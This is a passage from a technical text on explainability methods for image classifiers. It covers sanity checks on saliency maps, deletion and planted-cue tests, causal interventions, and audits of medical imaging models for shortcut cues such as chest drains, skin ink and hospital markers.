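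Every method except the raw gradient identifies the drain as the cause of the false alarm. These methods give different results when two pieces of evidence reinforce each other. Occlusion takes 11 seconds because it covers many small patches, but covering six cameras one at a time would take only seven runs.

### Choosing a method for a particular network

Researchers developed many of these methods for convolutional networks, but vision transformers are now common. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses a calculation called attention to mix information between them. By the last layer, the numbers stored for one patch may describe something elsewhere in the image.

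One method designed for transformers, attention rollout, multiplies the attention weights through the layers:

$$R_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)\,R_{l-1}$$

$A_l$ contains how much each patch contributes to every other patch in layer $l$, and $I$ accounts for what carries over to each patch from the layer before. The formula contains no class score, so the map for "collapsed lung" is identical to the map for "healthy". The map is therefore a poor tool for explaining why a model chose the wrong one.

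Nishankar and colleagues found that a method's ranking on one network was a poor guide to its ranking on another. They recorded how often the brightest point of each map fell inside a box around the object in a photograph. For Grad-CAM, this happened in 98% of images on a standard convolutional network and 93% on a standard vision transformer. On a transformer with linear attention, which needs less computation, the rate was 55%, compared with 61% for random points.

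These figures measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, but a drop below chance on one type of network is still a warning. The boxes were also large and central. When Nishankar and colleagues used the object's exact outline instead, no method they tested placed more than 60% of its attribution inside.

This may be why their advice to use Grad-CAM by default for most vision transformers fits badly with the X-ray results. Chapagai and colleagues used a transformer of the same standard design. For 38% of a set of Stanford findings, Grad-CAM's brightest point on the transformer fell on the area radiologists had marked, compared with 58% for the convolutional network. On the training hospital's images, the transformer's brightest point never fell on a marked collapsed lung. LIME and SHAP agreed moderately well with each other on the transformer but hardly at all with Grad-CAM, so the researchers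 relied on them instead.

Methods adapted to transformers also do better in tests that remove parts of the image and measure how the model's score changes. Elisha and colleagues tested how well maps separated the chosen class from a similar one. On a standard vision transformer, Grad-CAM scored 12.5, attention rollout 14.7 and Transformer Attribution, a relative of LRP, 18.5. On a convolutional network, Grad-CAM scored 22.6, well above SHAP and integrated gradients. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which some of the same researchers had developed, scored highest on both networks. In *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), rollout also scored lowest on transformers, at 0.27, compared with 0.34 for LRP and 0.38 for the paper's own method, BiCAM.

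These comparisons all used photographs or X-rays, so the suggestions for driving models in the following table are based on how the methods work rather than on test results.

| Model | Occasion | Where to start | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model of patient records | Any | The model's own terms | Overlooking a term that merely looks harmless |
| Neural network on patient records | Audit or review of one decision | Sampled Shapley values or integrated gradients, with similar patients as baselines | An unrealistic baseline |
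| Convolutional network on scans | Review of one decision | Grad-CAM | Too coarse to separate neighbouring objects |
| Convolutional network on scans | Audit before use | Grad-CAM on many images, then occlusion of suspicious regions | Missing evidence that lowers the score |
| Standard vision transformer | Audit or review of one decision | AttnLRP or Transformer Attribution, with LIME or SHAP as a cross-check | Relying on Grad-CAM for small findings |
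| Transformer with another form of attention | Audit or investigation | Occlusion or RISE over regions | No suitable LRP rules; Grad-CAM can fail with linear attention |
| End-to-end driving model | Investigation after harm | Exact Shapley values for the cameras, then occlusion within the important ones | Reducing the path to the wrong number |
| Any image network | Monitoring in service | Gradients or Grad-CAM, because of their speed | Flat gradients or a coarse grid |
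| Product without access to its weights | Audit or investigation | Occlusion, RISE or LIME | Masked images unlike the training data |

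## Testing the explanation and confirming the cause

A heatmap can look plausible without accurately reflecting how the network reached its decision. Analysts can check a map by randomising the network's weights, deleting the highest-scoring parts of the input, planting a known cue in the training data, and repeating the calculation. Passing these checks makes a map more credible, but to confirm that part of an input caused an error, the analyst has to change that part and run the network again.

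### Randomising the weights

If a heatmap describes what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They ran the test on a large network trained on photographs and on small ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

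Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a trained network. A map can't help anyone debug a network if a broken network would produce the same one.

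With integrated gradients, the shape of the bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized, although the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost immediately. The toy model shows how this can happen. For a healthy lung with a drain, integrated gradients gives 0 to the lung edge and 2 to the drain. If random weights change the score to $3L - D$, the attributions become 0 and −1. A map that shows only the size of each attribution still has all its colour on the drain, because the drain is the only one of the two features present in the image.

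Adebayo and colleagues also tested explanations by shuffling the training labels and training a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network could only guess on new images, but the maps from integrated gradients still outlined the digits, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. This test requires training a new network, which randomising the weights does not.

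Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of a sanity check depends on the task as well as the method. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map for a random network may highlight the right place by default. They built tasks in which the correct map would differ from the default one. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its map highlighted the espresso for the trained network but both halves for a random network.

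Yona and Greenfeld based this on example maps from two methods, which show that guided backpropagation can pass the test but not that it is reliable. They conclude that passing may be too weak a requirement to separate good methods from bad ones. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) supports this conclusion, since every method it compared passed on its synthetic task. For chest X-rays, this means running the test on images that contain several things the network might use. In the toy example with both a collapse and a drain visible, the random weights change the lung edge's attribution from 2 to 3 and the drain's from 3 to −1, so the lung edge now ranks above the drain.

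Researchers still use the test and have extended it to other kinds of network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both versions to networks that locate and name objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of a vision transformer and found that the old and new maps were more similar by one measure of correlation than by another. An analyst should therefore choose the measure, and the level of similarity that counts as a failure, before looking at the results.

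### Deleting and inserting the highest-scored parts

An attribution map can depend on the network's weights and still rank the inputs wrongly. The deletion test removes parts of the input from highest attribution to lowest and records the network's score after each removal. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly. The insertion test starts from the baseline and adds parts in the same order, so a good ranking makes the score rise quickly. Researchers usually summarise each test by the area under its score curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

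In the toy false alarm, the plain gradient ranks the lung edge first. The image has no displaced edge, so deleting that input has no effect, and the score stays at 1 until the drain is deleted too. Integrated gradients ranks the drain first, so the score drops to −1 at the first deletion. Integrated gradients therefore does better on the test, which is the correct result.

Almost any score for a real image will fall once enough of the image is deleted. The analyst therefore needs a comparison, such as deleting the same number of regions in random order. If deleting regions in the order the attribution ranks them lowers the score no faster than random deletion, the ranking is useless for this image, however convincing it looks.

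*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes changing the input as the dominant way to evaluate attributions, but cites a finding by Tomsett and colleagues that this test ranks attribution methods inconsistently. One likely reason is that the result depends on what replaces the deleted parts of the input. The test also favours methods such as occlusion and RISE, which themselves work by hiding parts of the image.

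Some researchers retrain the network on images with the highest-scored parts missing, so that images with gaps no longer differ from its training data. This can help compare explanation methods in general, but someone investigating an error needs to explain the network that made it, and retraining produces a different one.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) proposed tests based on trends and checked them on a network that had learned to associate blue sky with aeroplanes. Integrated gradients did worse on these tests than a variant that averages over noisy copies of the image and squares the results. In one example, the variant marked the sky as the important feature, while integrated gradients marked both the sky and the aeroplane. The researchers could judge which explanation was better only because they had put the sky in the images.

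### Planting a known cue

Nobody knows everything an ordinary network relies on, but researchers can train one to rely mainly on a cue they choose. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues pasted birds onto pictures of sky and dogs onto pictures of bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the network labeled 97% of them with the animal paired with that background in training, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background.

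They then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two versions of the correct map, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 0 for images with no structure in common and 1 for identical ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a map that marked the whole background and nothing else, and the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a more lenient version, which weights the background by the method's own map of the background without the animal. This version therefore partly compares each method with itself. Even so, most of the methods highlighted the planted cue.

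The same methods could not identify wrong labels in the training data. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels, and the maps for the mislabelled images were very similar to those from a network trained with the right labels, with SSIMs of 0.73 to 0.99.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. From the hand X-rays, a network estimated the patient's stage of bone development. The researchers planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as a cue in images of only one class.

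To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% of the images switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue. The table shows results for the tag on the hand X-rays, where the ideal map marks only the tag.

| SSIM between | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
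|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal map and map from a network that uses the tag (tag visible) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Ideal map and map from a network that ignores the tag (tag visible) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Maps from the two networks (no tag in the image) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps mark a visible tag fairly well when the network uses it, but they also mark it when the network ignores it, and the difference is not large. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of the network that ignored the tag were closer to the ideal (0.76) than those of the network that used it (0.71). A tag highlighted on a map is therefore a reason to test whether the network relies on it, but is poor evidence by itself that it does.

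### Cues that nobody suspects

In the last row of the table, an engineer doesn't know to look for a tag and happens to examine X-rays without one. An attribution map can only assign credit to things in the image, so no map of these X-rays will point to a tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods would conclusively alert her.

Three of the four methods produced rather different maps for the two networks, with SSIMs below 0.4. That difference would not help someone who has only one of the networks much, since maps can differ about as much between two sound networks trained in the same way. Reliance on blurred backgrounds was even harder to detect, and every method did poorly at revealing it, even when the researchers knew about the blur and the image contained it.

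Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. Warning people about possible spurious cues did not lower the median further. Only the group given both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how sensitive a network is to a concept the user names, such as stripes.

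The 2020 study had found something similar with 54 people. Most noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the network for sale. Participants rejected the network trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, challenge part of this by pointing out that the SSIM scores are hard to interpret. In one example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 and perfect ones scored 1. They replaced the human viewer with a second network, trained to tell from a heatmap alone whether the first network relied on a planted cue. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, and kept 30 of each for the final test.

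On simple drawn shapes, the second network was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on images without the cue, as long as they came from the class that usually had it. So the heatmaps contained information about the cue that people often could not see. An auditor can't easily use this method, because the second network has to learn from many networks whose cues are already known. Still, the result suggests that people miss unknown cues partly because they have trouble reading the heatmaps.

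Planting a cue is most useful when an auditor already suspects a particular one. If she suspects that a network relies on drains, she can add drain-like lines to the training images of one class, retrain the network, confirm that it uses the lines, and check whether her explanation method finds them. If the method misses them, a map of the original network that doesn't highlight drains is no evidence that the network ignores them. Finding the lines is less informative, since a planted cue is usually more obvious than a natural one.

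### Eight methods on chest X-rays

The simplest test is to run the same attribution method twice on the same network and image, which matters for methods that use random sampling, such as LIME. A stricter test is to retrain the network from different starting weights and compare the attribution maps from the two networks.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, combined this with weight randomisation and a comparison with radiologists' markings. They tested eight saliency methods on Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 convolutional networks, using 10,675 X-rays from a collapsed-lung dataset and 14,863 from a pneumonia dataset.

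To compare the maps with the markings, they treated each pixel's attribution as a prediction that the pixel lay inside the marked area. They measured agreement by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when the map highlights all of the marked area and nothing else. They also scored an "average mask", the average of the markings from the other X-rays. It is the same for every patient, so it uses no information from the image.

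| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best attribution method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst attribution method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI beat the average mask. Arun and colleagues sensibly recommend using a network trained to locate abnormalities when the goal is to find them. But these figures measure plausibility. The researchers acknowledge that a chest tube can influence a classifier and lie mostly outside the marked area. A map that faithfully shows a network's reliance on the tube will therefore score badly.

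The other tests do not have this problem. In the next table, a map counts as sensitive to the weights if randomising all the weights changes it at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray would. It counts as repeatable if its SSIM with the map from a second network is above 0.5. Each cell gives the result for collapsed lung, then for pneumonia.

| Method | Sensitive to weights | Repeatable after retraining | Repeatable on another design |
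|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No, yes | No, no | No, no |
| SmoothGrad | No, yes | No, no | No, no |
| Integrated gradients | No, no | No, no | No, no |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | No, yes | No, no | No, no |
| Grad-CAM | Yes, yes | No, yes | No, yes |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes, yes | No, yes | No, no |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | No, yes |
| XRAI | No, no | Yes, yes | No, yes |

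XRAI came closest to the radiologists' markings and had the most repeatable maps, with SSIMs after retraining of 0.643 for collapsed lung and 0.836 for pneumonia. Yet it failed the weight randomisation test on both datasets. These results may be connected, because XRAI's segments follow the outlines in the picture whatever the network has learned. A method that ignored the network would be perfectly repeatable, so repeatability means little until the method has passed a sensitivity test.

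Guided backpropagation passed here, although it had failed in 2018. Both the images and the threshold for passing were different, and the difference in images fits Yona and Greenfeld's argument. Arun and colleagues set a separate threshold for each method, equal to the average similarity between its maps of different patients. The more alike a method's maps are, the higher its threshold and the more easily it passes, so a method with grainy, varied maps may fail. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), an earlier short paper by the same group on the pneumonia images, compared five methods by other measures and found Grad-CAM the most sensitive to both weights and labels. Grad-CAM's sensitivity to the weights is the most consistent finding across these studies.

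Poor repeatability after retraining doesn't always mean the explanation method is flawed. If two networks rely on different inputs, as the ventilator networks did, faithful maps of them should differ. A hospital can still learn from the difference that a map of last year's version may not apply to this year's.

Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. LIME and the common approximations of Shapley values both hide parts of the image, so they can make the same mistake. Disagreement may only mean that the methods measure different things, as occlusion and integrated gradients do for an image of a collapsed lung with a chest drain. When methods disagree, it is sensible to list every part of the image that any of them ranks highly and test each one directly.

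### A proof that scores can mislead

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a better calculation can't solve some of these problems. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

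A model with one input is enough to see the difficulty. Suppose the input is 2 and the baseline is 0, and consider three possible models:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \min(2x,\,2), \qquad h(x) = \min(3x,\,4-x)$$

All three functions equal 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so every complete method gives the input an attribution of 2. But if the input increases slightly, $f$ rises, $g$ stays the same and $h$ falls. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which of these will happen.

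The theorem makes this general. A user wants to decide between two accounts of how the model behaves near a particular input, for example that it ignores small changes to a watermark or that it responds to them. Sensitivity is the probability that the user detects the response when there is one, and specificity is the probability that the user correctly reports none. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit each account. For any rule based only on the attribution,

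$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Guessing at random achieves equality, so no such rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that inputs can vary around the case in question, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in either way near the input and have simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption, but linear models do not, and attributions describe linear models correctly.

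This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that every attribution is wrong. Attributions might work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The image experiments changed single pixels, usually by up to 10% of their range, so they are less informative about the effect of hiding a whole drain.

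*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds an impossibility result for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also shows that attributions to groups of inputs can avoid this problem, which is another reason to score regions rather than individual pixels.

Bilodeau and colleagues' own advice is to decide exactly what the question is and then answer it by running the model repeatedly. Suppose the model's output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in one input, the user cares about changes of up to $\delta$ in that input, and only a response of at least $\varepsilon$ matters. Trying $n$ random changes never produces a false alarm, and detects a real response with probability

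$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If the fraction is 0.1, 22 runs detect a real response about 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs that change together. In one example, ten watermark pixels needed roughly 20,000 runs. An attribution is still useful for choosing what to test, because nobody can try every combination of changes to an image.

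### From a high score to a cause

A high attribution is a hypothesis about what caused an output. Barez and colleagues describe a growing demand for falsifiable and reproducible claims about how networks work, and an intervention makes a claim about an error falsifiable. If the drain caused the false alarm, removing only the drain from the X-ray should make the false alarm disappear. In the toy model, the score moves from 1 to −1 and the report changes to "no collapse", which is consistent with the hypothesis. If the score had stayed at 1, the hypothesis would have been wrong, however high the drain's attribution was.

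A suspected cause can be tested for necessity and sufficiency. A part of the input is necessary for a decision if removing only that part changes the decision. It is sufficient if adding it to a reference input that lacks it produces the decision. Here the reference is a healthy patient without a drain, whose score is −1.

| Image | Part tested | Score after removing it | Necessary? | Score after adding it to the reference | Sufficient? |
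|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy lung with drain (score 1) | Drain | −1 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Collapse with drain (score 4) | Drain | 0 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Collapse with drain (score 4) | Lung edge | 1 | No | 0 | No |

An input can be sufficient for a network's decision without being necessary. This happens when a patient has two drains and the network responds to either one. An analyst who finds such an input should look for a second piece of evidence and remove the two together. An input can also be necessary but not sufficient, as when a network reports a collapse only if both a drain and a breathing tube are present. *SUNY* (2023) builds its heatmaps from these two properties, but an analyst can test for them with any method, with or without a heatmap.

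When a model misses a finding, the intervention is to add the input suspected to be missing. In the toy example, adding a drain to the case of untreated lung collapse raises the score from 0 to 4, which confirms that the model missed the collapse because there was no drain.

Intervening on one image shows what caused one decision, so the analyst has to repeat the intervention on many images to find out whether the network depends on drains in general. To confirm their planted cues, Adebayo and colleagues measured the proportion of images that switch class when the cue appears, which is a measure of sufficiency over a whole set. A hospital could do the same with pictures of drains, even if it can't see the product's weights. It should also record how far the score moves, because a fall from 4 to 0.1 leaves the report unchanged but shows a strong dependence.

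Analysts with access to the network can also change its internal values. They run it on the X-ray with the drain and on a similar one without it, then repeat the first run with some internal values replaced by those from the second. If replacing the values of a few units removes the false alarm, those units carried the drain's influence. This locates the problem within the network, though the mixture of values may be one that no real image would produce.

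### When the edit itself changes the output

Removing a drain from a medical image means replacing its pixels with others. If the replacement is a black rectangle, the network's output may change because of the rectangle rather than the drain's absence.

Suppose the toy model also adds 3 to the score whenever it detects a sharp-edged rectangle. Covering the drain in the false-alarm image now gives $-1 + 3 = 2$, so the model still reports a collapse and the analyst wrongly concludes that the drain didn't cause the error. If the model instead subtracts 2 when it detects a rectangle, covering an empty corner of the image removes the false alarm, so the corner seems to be the cause.

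The analyst can catch both mistakes with a control edit, placing the same rectangle on a part of the image that should not matter and comparing the two results. With the rectangle that adds 3, covering the corner gives 4 and covering the drain gives 2. The difference of 2 is the drain's real contribution. This subtraction is exact only if the effects of the rectangle and the drain add up, so it is better to start with an edit that disturbs the network less.

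Blurring the drain avoids a hard edge, but a network could respond to the blur itself. Some networks in the 2022 planted-cue experiments had learned to use a blurred background as evidence for a class.

Inpainting fills the gap with new pixels that match the surroundings, often using another neural network. The result can look like an ordinary X-ray, but the software can only estimate what was behind the drain. It may add a faint lung edge where there was none, or continue the drain across the gap because both ends are still visible. Masking an area well beyond the drain and checking the filled area by eye will catch the obvious cases.

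A generative model can produce a complete counterfactual image, a version of the same X-ray with one property changed. This helps when the suspected cause is a property such as image contrast or the patient's age rather than a separate object. But the model may change other things too. If most patients with drains in its training data had collapsed lungs, it may also add a collapse when asked to add a drain, and the experiment can no longer separate the effects of the two. Comparing the edited image with the original pixel by pixel shows where changes occurred, but not which of them affected the network's decision.

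In driving, engineers can rebuild a scene in a simulator and run it again without the suspected object. The simulator recalculates shadows, reflections and the view from every camera, and engineers can see what the car does next as well as what it plans. Rebuilding the scene takes much more work, and simulated images differ from real ones. Engineers therefore need to reproduce the original error in the simulator before they can treat its disappearance as evidence that the object caused it.

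| Way of removing the suspect | Best use | What can go wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or grey patch | Quick screening of many regions | The network reacts to the patch | Same patch on an irrelevant area |
| Blur | Fine detail, such as text | Blur is itself a cue | Same blur elsewhere |
| Inpainting | Separate objects on a scan | The fill adds new evidence or restores the object | Inpaint an area with no object; try a second program |
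| Generated counterfactual image | Properties spread over the whole image | Other properties change as well | Compare with the original; regenerate it with no change requested |
| Simulator | Driving scenes | Simulated images are unlike the camera's | Reproduce the original error first |

No single replacement for the suspect part of an image is reliable for every network. If a black patch, an inpainted background and tissue copied from elsewhere in the same X-ray all cancel the false alarm, and none of the control edits does, the result is probably not due to the choice of replacement.

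### What to conclude from the results

An analyst who already suspects a particular cause can intervene on it without first testing the map. Those tests matter most when there are too many possible causes to try, or when somebody wants to use the absence of a highlight as evidence that a network is sound.

| Result | Conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The map hardly changes with random weights, even on images with several possible cues | The map mostly reflects the image | Discard it and use another method |
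| The map changes, but deleting its top regions works no better than random deletion | The ranking is wrong for this image | Try larger regions, another baseline or another method |
| The map passes both tests, but the method misses a planted cue of the suspected kind | A clean map is no evidence against that cue | Add and remove the cue directly |
| The method also marks the planted cue in a network that ignores it | A highlight on that cue is weak evidence | Add and remove the cue directly |
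| Methods disagree, or the map changes from run to run | The evidence does not single out a cause | Intervene on every part that any map ranks highly |
| Removing the suspect flips the decision, and control edits do not | The suspect was necessary for this decision | Repeat on other images to see how common the problem is |
| Removing the suspect changes nothing, but adding it to other images triggers the error | The suspect is sufficient, and other evidence supports the same output | Remove the suspect together with the next candidates |
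| Control edits flip the decision too | The edit is disturbing the network | Use a more natural replacement |
| No edit flips the decision | The cause may be spread across the input, or may not be in the input at all | Try combinations, and recheck the threshold and the label |

When the map and a well-controlled intervention conflict, the analyst should believe the intervention.

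## Auditing a medical model for misleading cues before use

Before using a model, a hospital can search its decisions for cues unrelated to the disease. The auditor doesn't know in advance which decisions rely on such cues, and some of the decisions that do will be correct, like the toy model's report for the patient with both a collapsed lung and a drain.

### The steps of an audit

1. Collect false alarms, missed findings and confident correct answers, all from images that the model did not see in training. A shortcut that works most of the time will mainly show up in the correct answers.
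2. Compute an attribution for each image, with the same output and baseline throughout so that the maps are comparable.
3. Group similar maps, by eye if there are a few hundred and by clustering if there are more.
4. Ask a specialist to name whatever recurs in each group. A radiologist can identify a heart monitor wire where an engineer sees a bright line. She should first look at the images without the maps, because a map draws attention away from everything it leaves dark.
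5. Add or remove the suspected cue, with control edits, and see whether the output changes.
6. Label the cue across the whole test set and measure accuracy separately with and without it.
7. Repair the model, restrict its use or reject it.

The number of images to inspect depends on how rare a cue the auditor wants to catch. If a cue drives a fraction $p$ of the decisions, a random sample of $n$ images has probability $(1-p)^n$ of containing no example of it. For a cue behind 5% of decisions, 60 images give a 95% chance of including at least one example. A single odd explanation map is easy to dismiss, though, and a 95% chance of seeing at least three requires about 125 images.

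### Cues that people found without a heatmap

Researchers discovered three of the best-known shortcuts in medical models largely without heatmaps. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems to test whether pneumonia detectors work at hospitals that did not supply their training data. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

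The AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled images was misleading. The network reached only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. The pooled figure was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH's, so a network could do well by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its heatmaps highlighted, among other things, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. The heatmaps illustrate a cue available to the pneumonia network, but they don't show that the pneumonia network used it, because they explain the second network's decisions.

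Changing the training data gave better evidence. Zech and colleagues built training cohorts of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network's AUROC was 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai's rate was 99 times the NIH's, the AUROCs were 0.899 and 0.641. The network evidently exploited the difference in pneumonia rates, though the experiment doesn't show which marks it used to tell the hospitals apart.

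The chest drain in the toy model also has a real counterpart. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH's public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's false alarms and missed findings, and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The team then labelled the drains in the test set.

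| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUROC | Share of "collapse" reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain (20% of cases) | 0.77 | 60% |

Despite a respectable overall AUROC of 0.87, the network did worst on the patients who most needed the diagnosis, those without a drain. Patients with a drain are already being treated, but an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

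A difference between patients with and without drains is weaker evidence than an intervention, because the collapsed lungs that doctors drain may also have larger collapses that are easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that, in the datasets it examined, a model's score for collapsed lung was consistently higher when a drain was present, even among patients whose lungs had not collapsed, for whom the size of the collapse can't explain the difference.

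Intervening on a suspected cue is easy with skin lesions, because a doctor can photograph the same mole with and without it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma detector this way after it had been approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas before and after marking the skin with the violet ink that surgeons use. They also cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink.

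| Images | Benign moles correctly cleared | False alarms (of 107) | Melanomas detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 84.1% | 17 | 95.7% |
| Ink | 45.8% | 58 | 100% |
| Cropped | 97.2% | 3 | 100% |

Heatmaps from plain gradients also highlighted the ink, but the researchers had chosen to test ink before they made any heatmaps, and the comparison of photographs would have been just as convincing without them. The cropped images are also useful to an auditor because the network did better on them than on the images that never had ink. Something else around the moles may have been misleading the network, or it may work better when the mole fills the frame.

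### COVID-19 detectors

Attributions contributed more to the audit in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). Early in the pandemic, several teams published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. Their positive and negative images came from different sources, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues trained similar networks on 408 positive X-rays, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They also built a second dataset from a single region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts.

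DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks had AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from the sources they were trained on. When each was tested on the other dataset, the AUROCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks showed the same drop. The drop also appeared when an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so mismatched labelling is unlikely to explain it.

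The external test revealed a problem, and the heatmaps suggested its source. DeGrave and colleagues made them with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case X-rays without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the left-or-right markers, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image and the shoulders.

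The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, a change in probability from about one in a million to one half. The positive image's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of about 99%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log-odds as much as the marker swap had, and only four raised the negative image's as much. The marker therefore had a very large effect on both images, but it was not necessary for the positive result, which other evidence, real or spurious, also supported. Moving the shoulders of a negative image into the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised its log-odds by more than 6.

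Without the maps, the team would have had a long list of differences between the datasets and little idea which to test first. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* is a useful contrast. Its Grad-CAM maps mostly marked the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, which looked reassuring, but finer gradient maps of the same network also marked monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. The researchers say only that these are "possibly" shortcuts. Erasing the wires and running the network again could settle the question.

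### Grouping thousands of heatmaps

A dataset of 100,000 X-rays produces too many heatmaps for a person to study individually. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) proposed spectral relevance analysis, which automatically sorts the heatmaps into groups, so a person has only a few groups to inspect. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

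The analyst chooses a class, such as "horse", and computes a map for every image of it with layer-wise relevance propagation. She shrinks the maps to the same small size, which speeds up the calculation and removes distracting detail. She then measures how similar each pair of maps is and stores the results in a matrix $W$. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of $W$'s row totals, a common form of spectral clustering uses the eigenvalues of

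$$L = I - D^{-1/2}\,W\,D^{-1/2}$$

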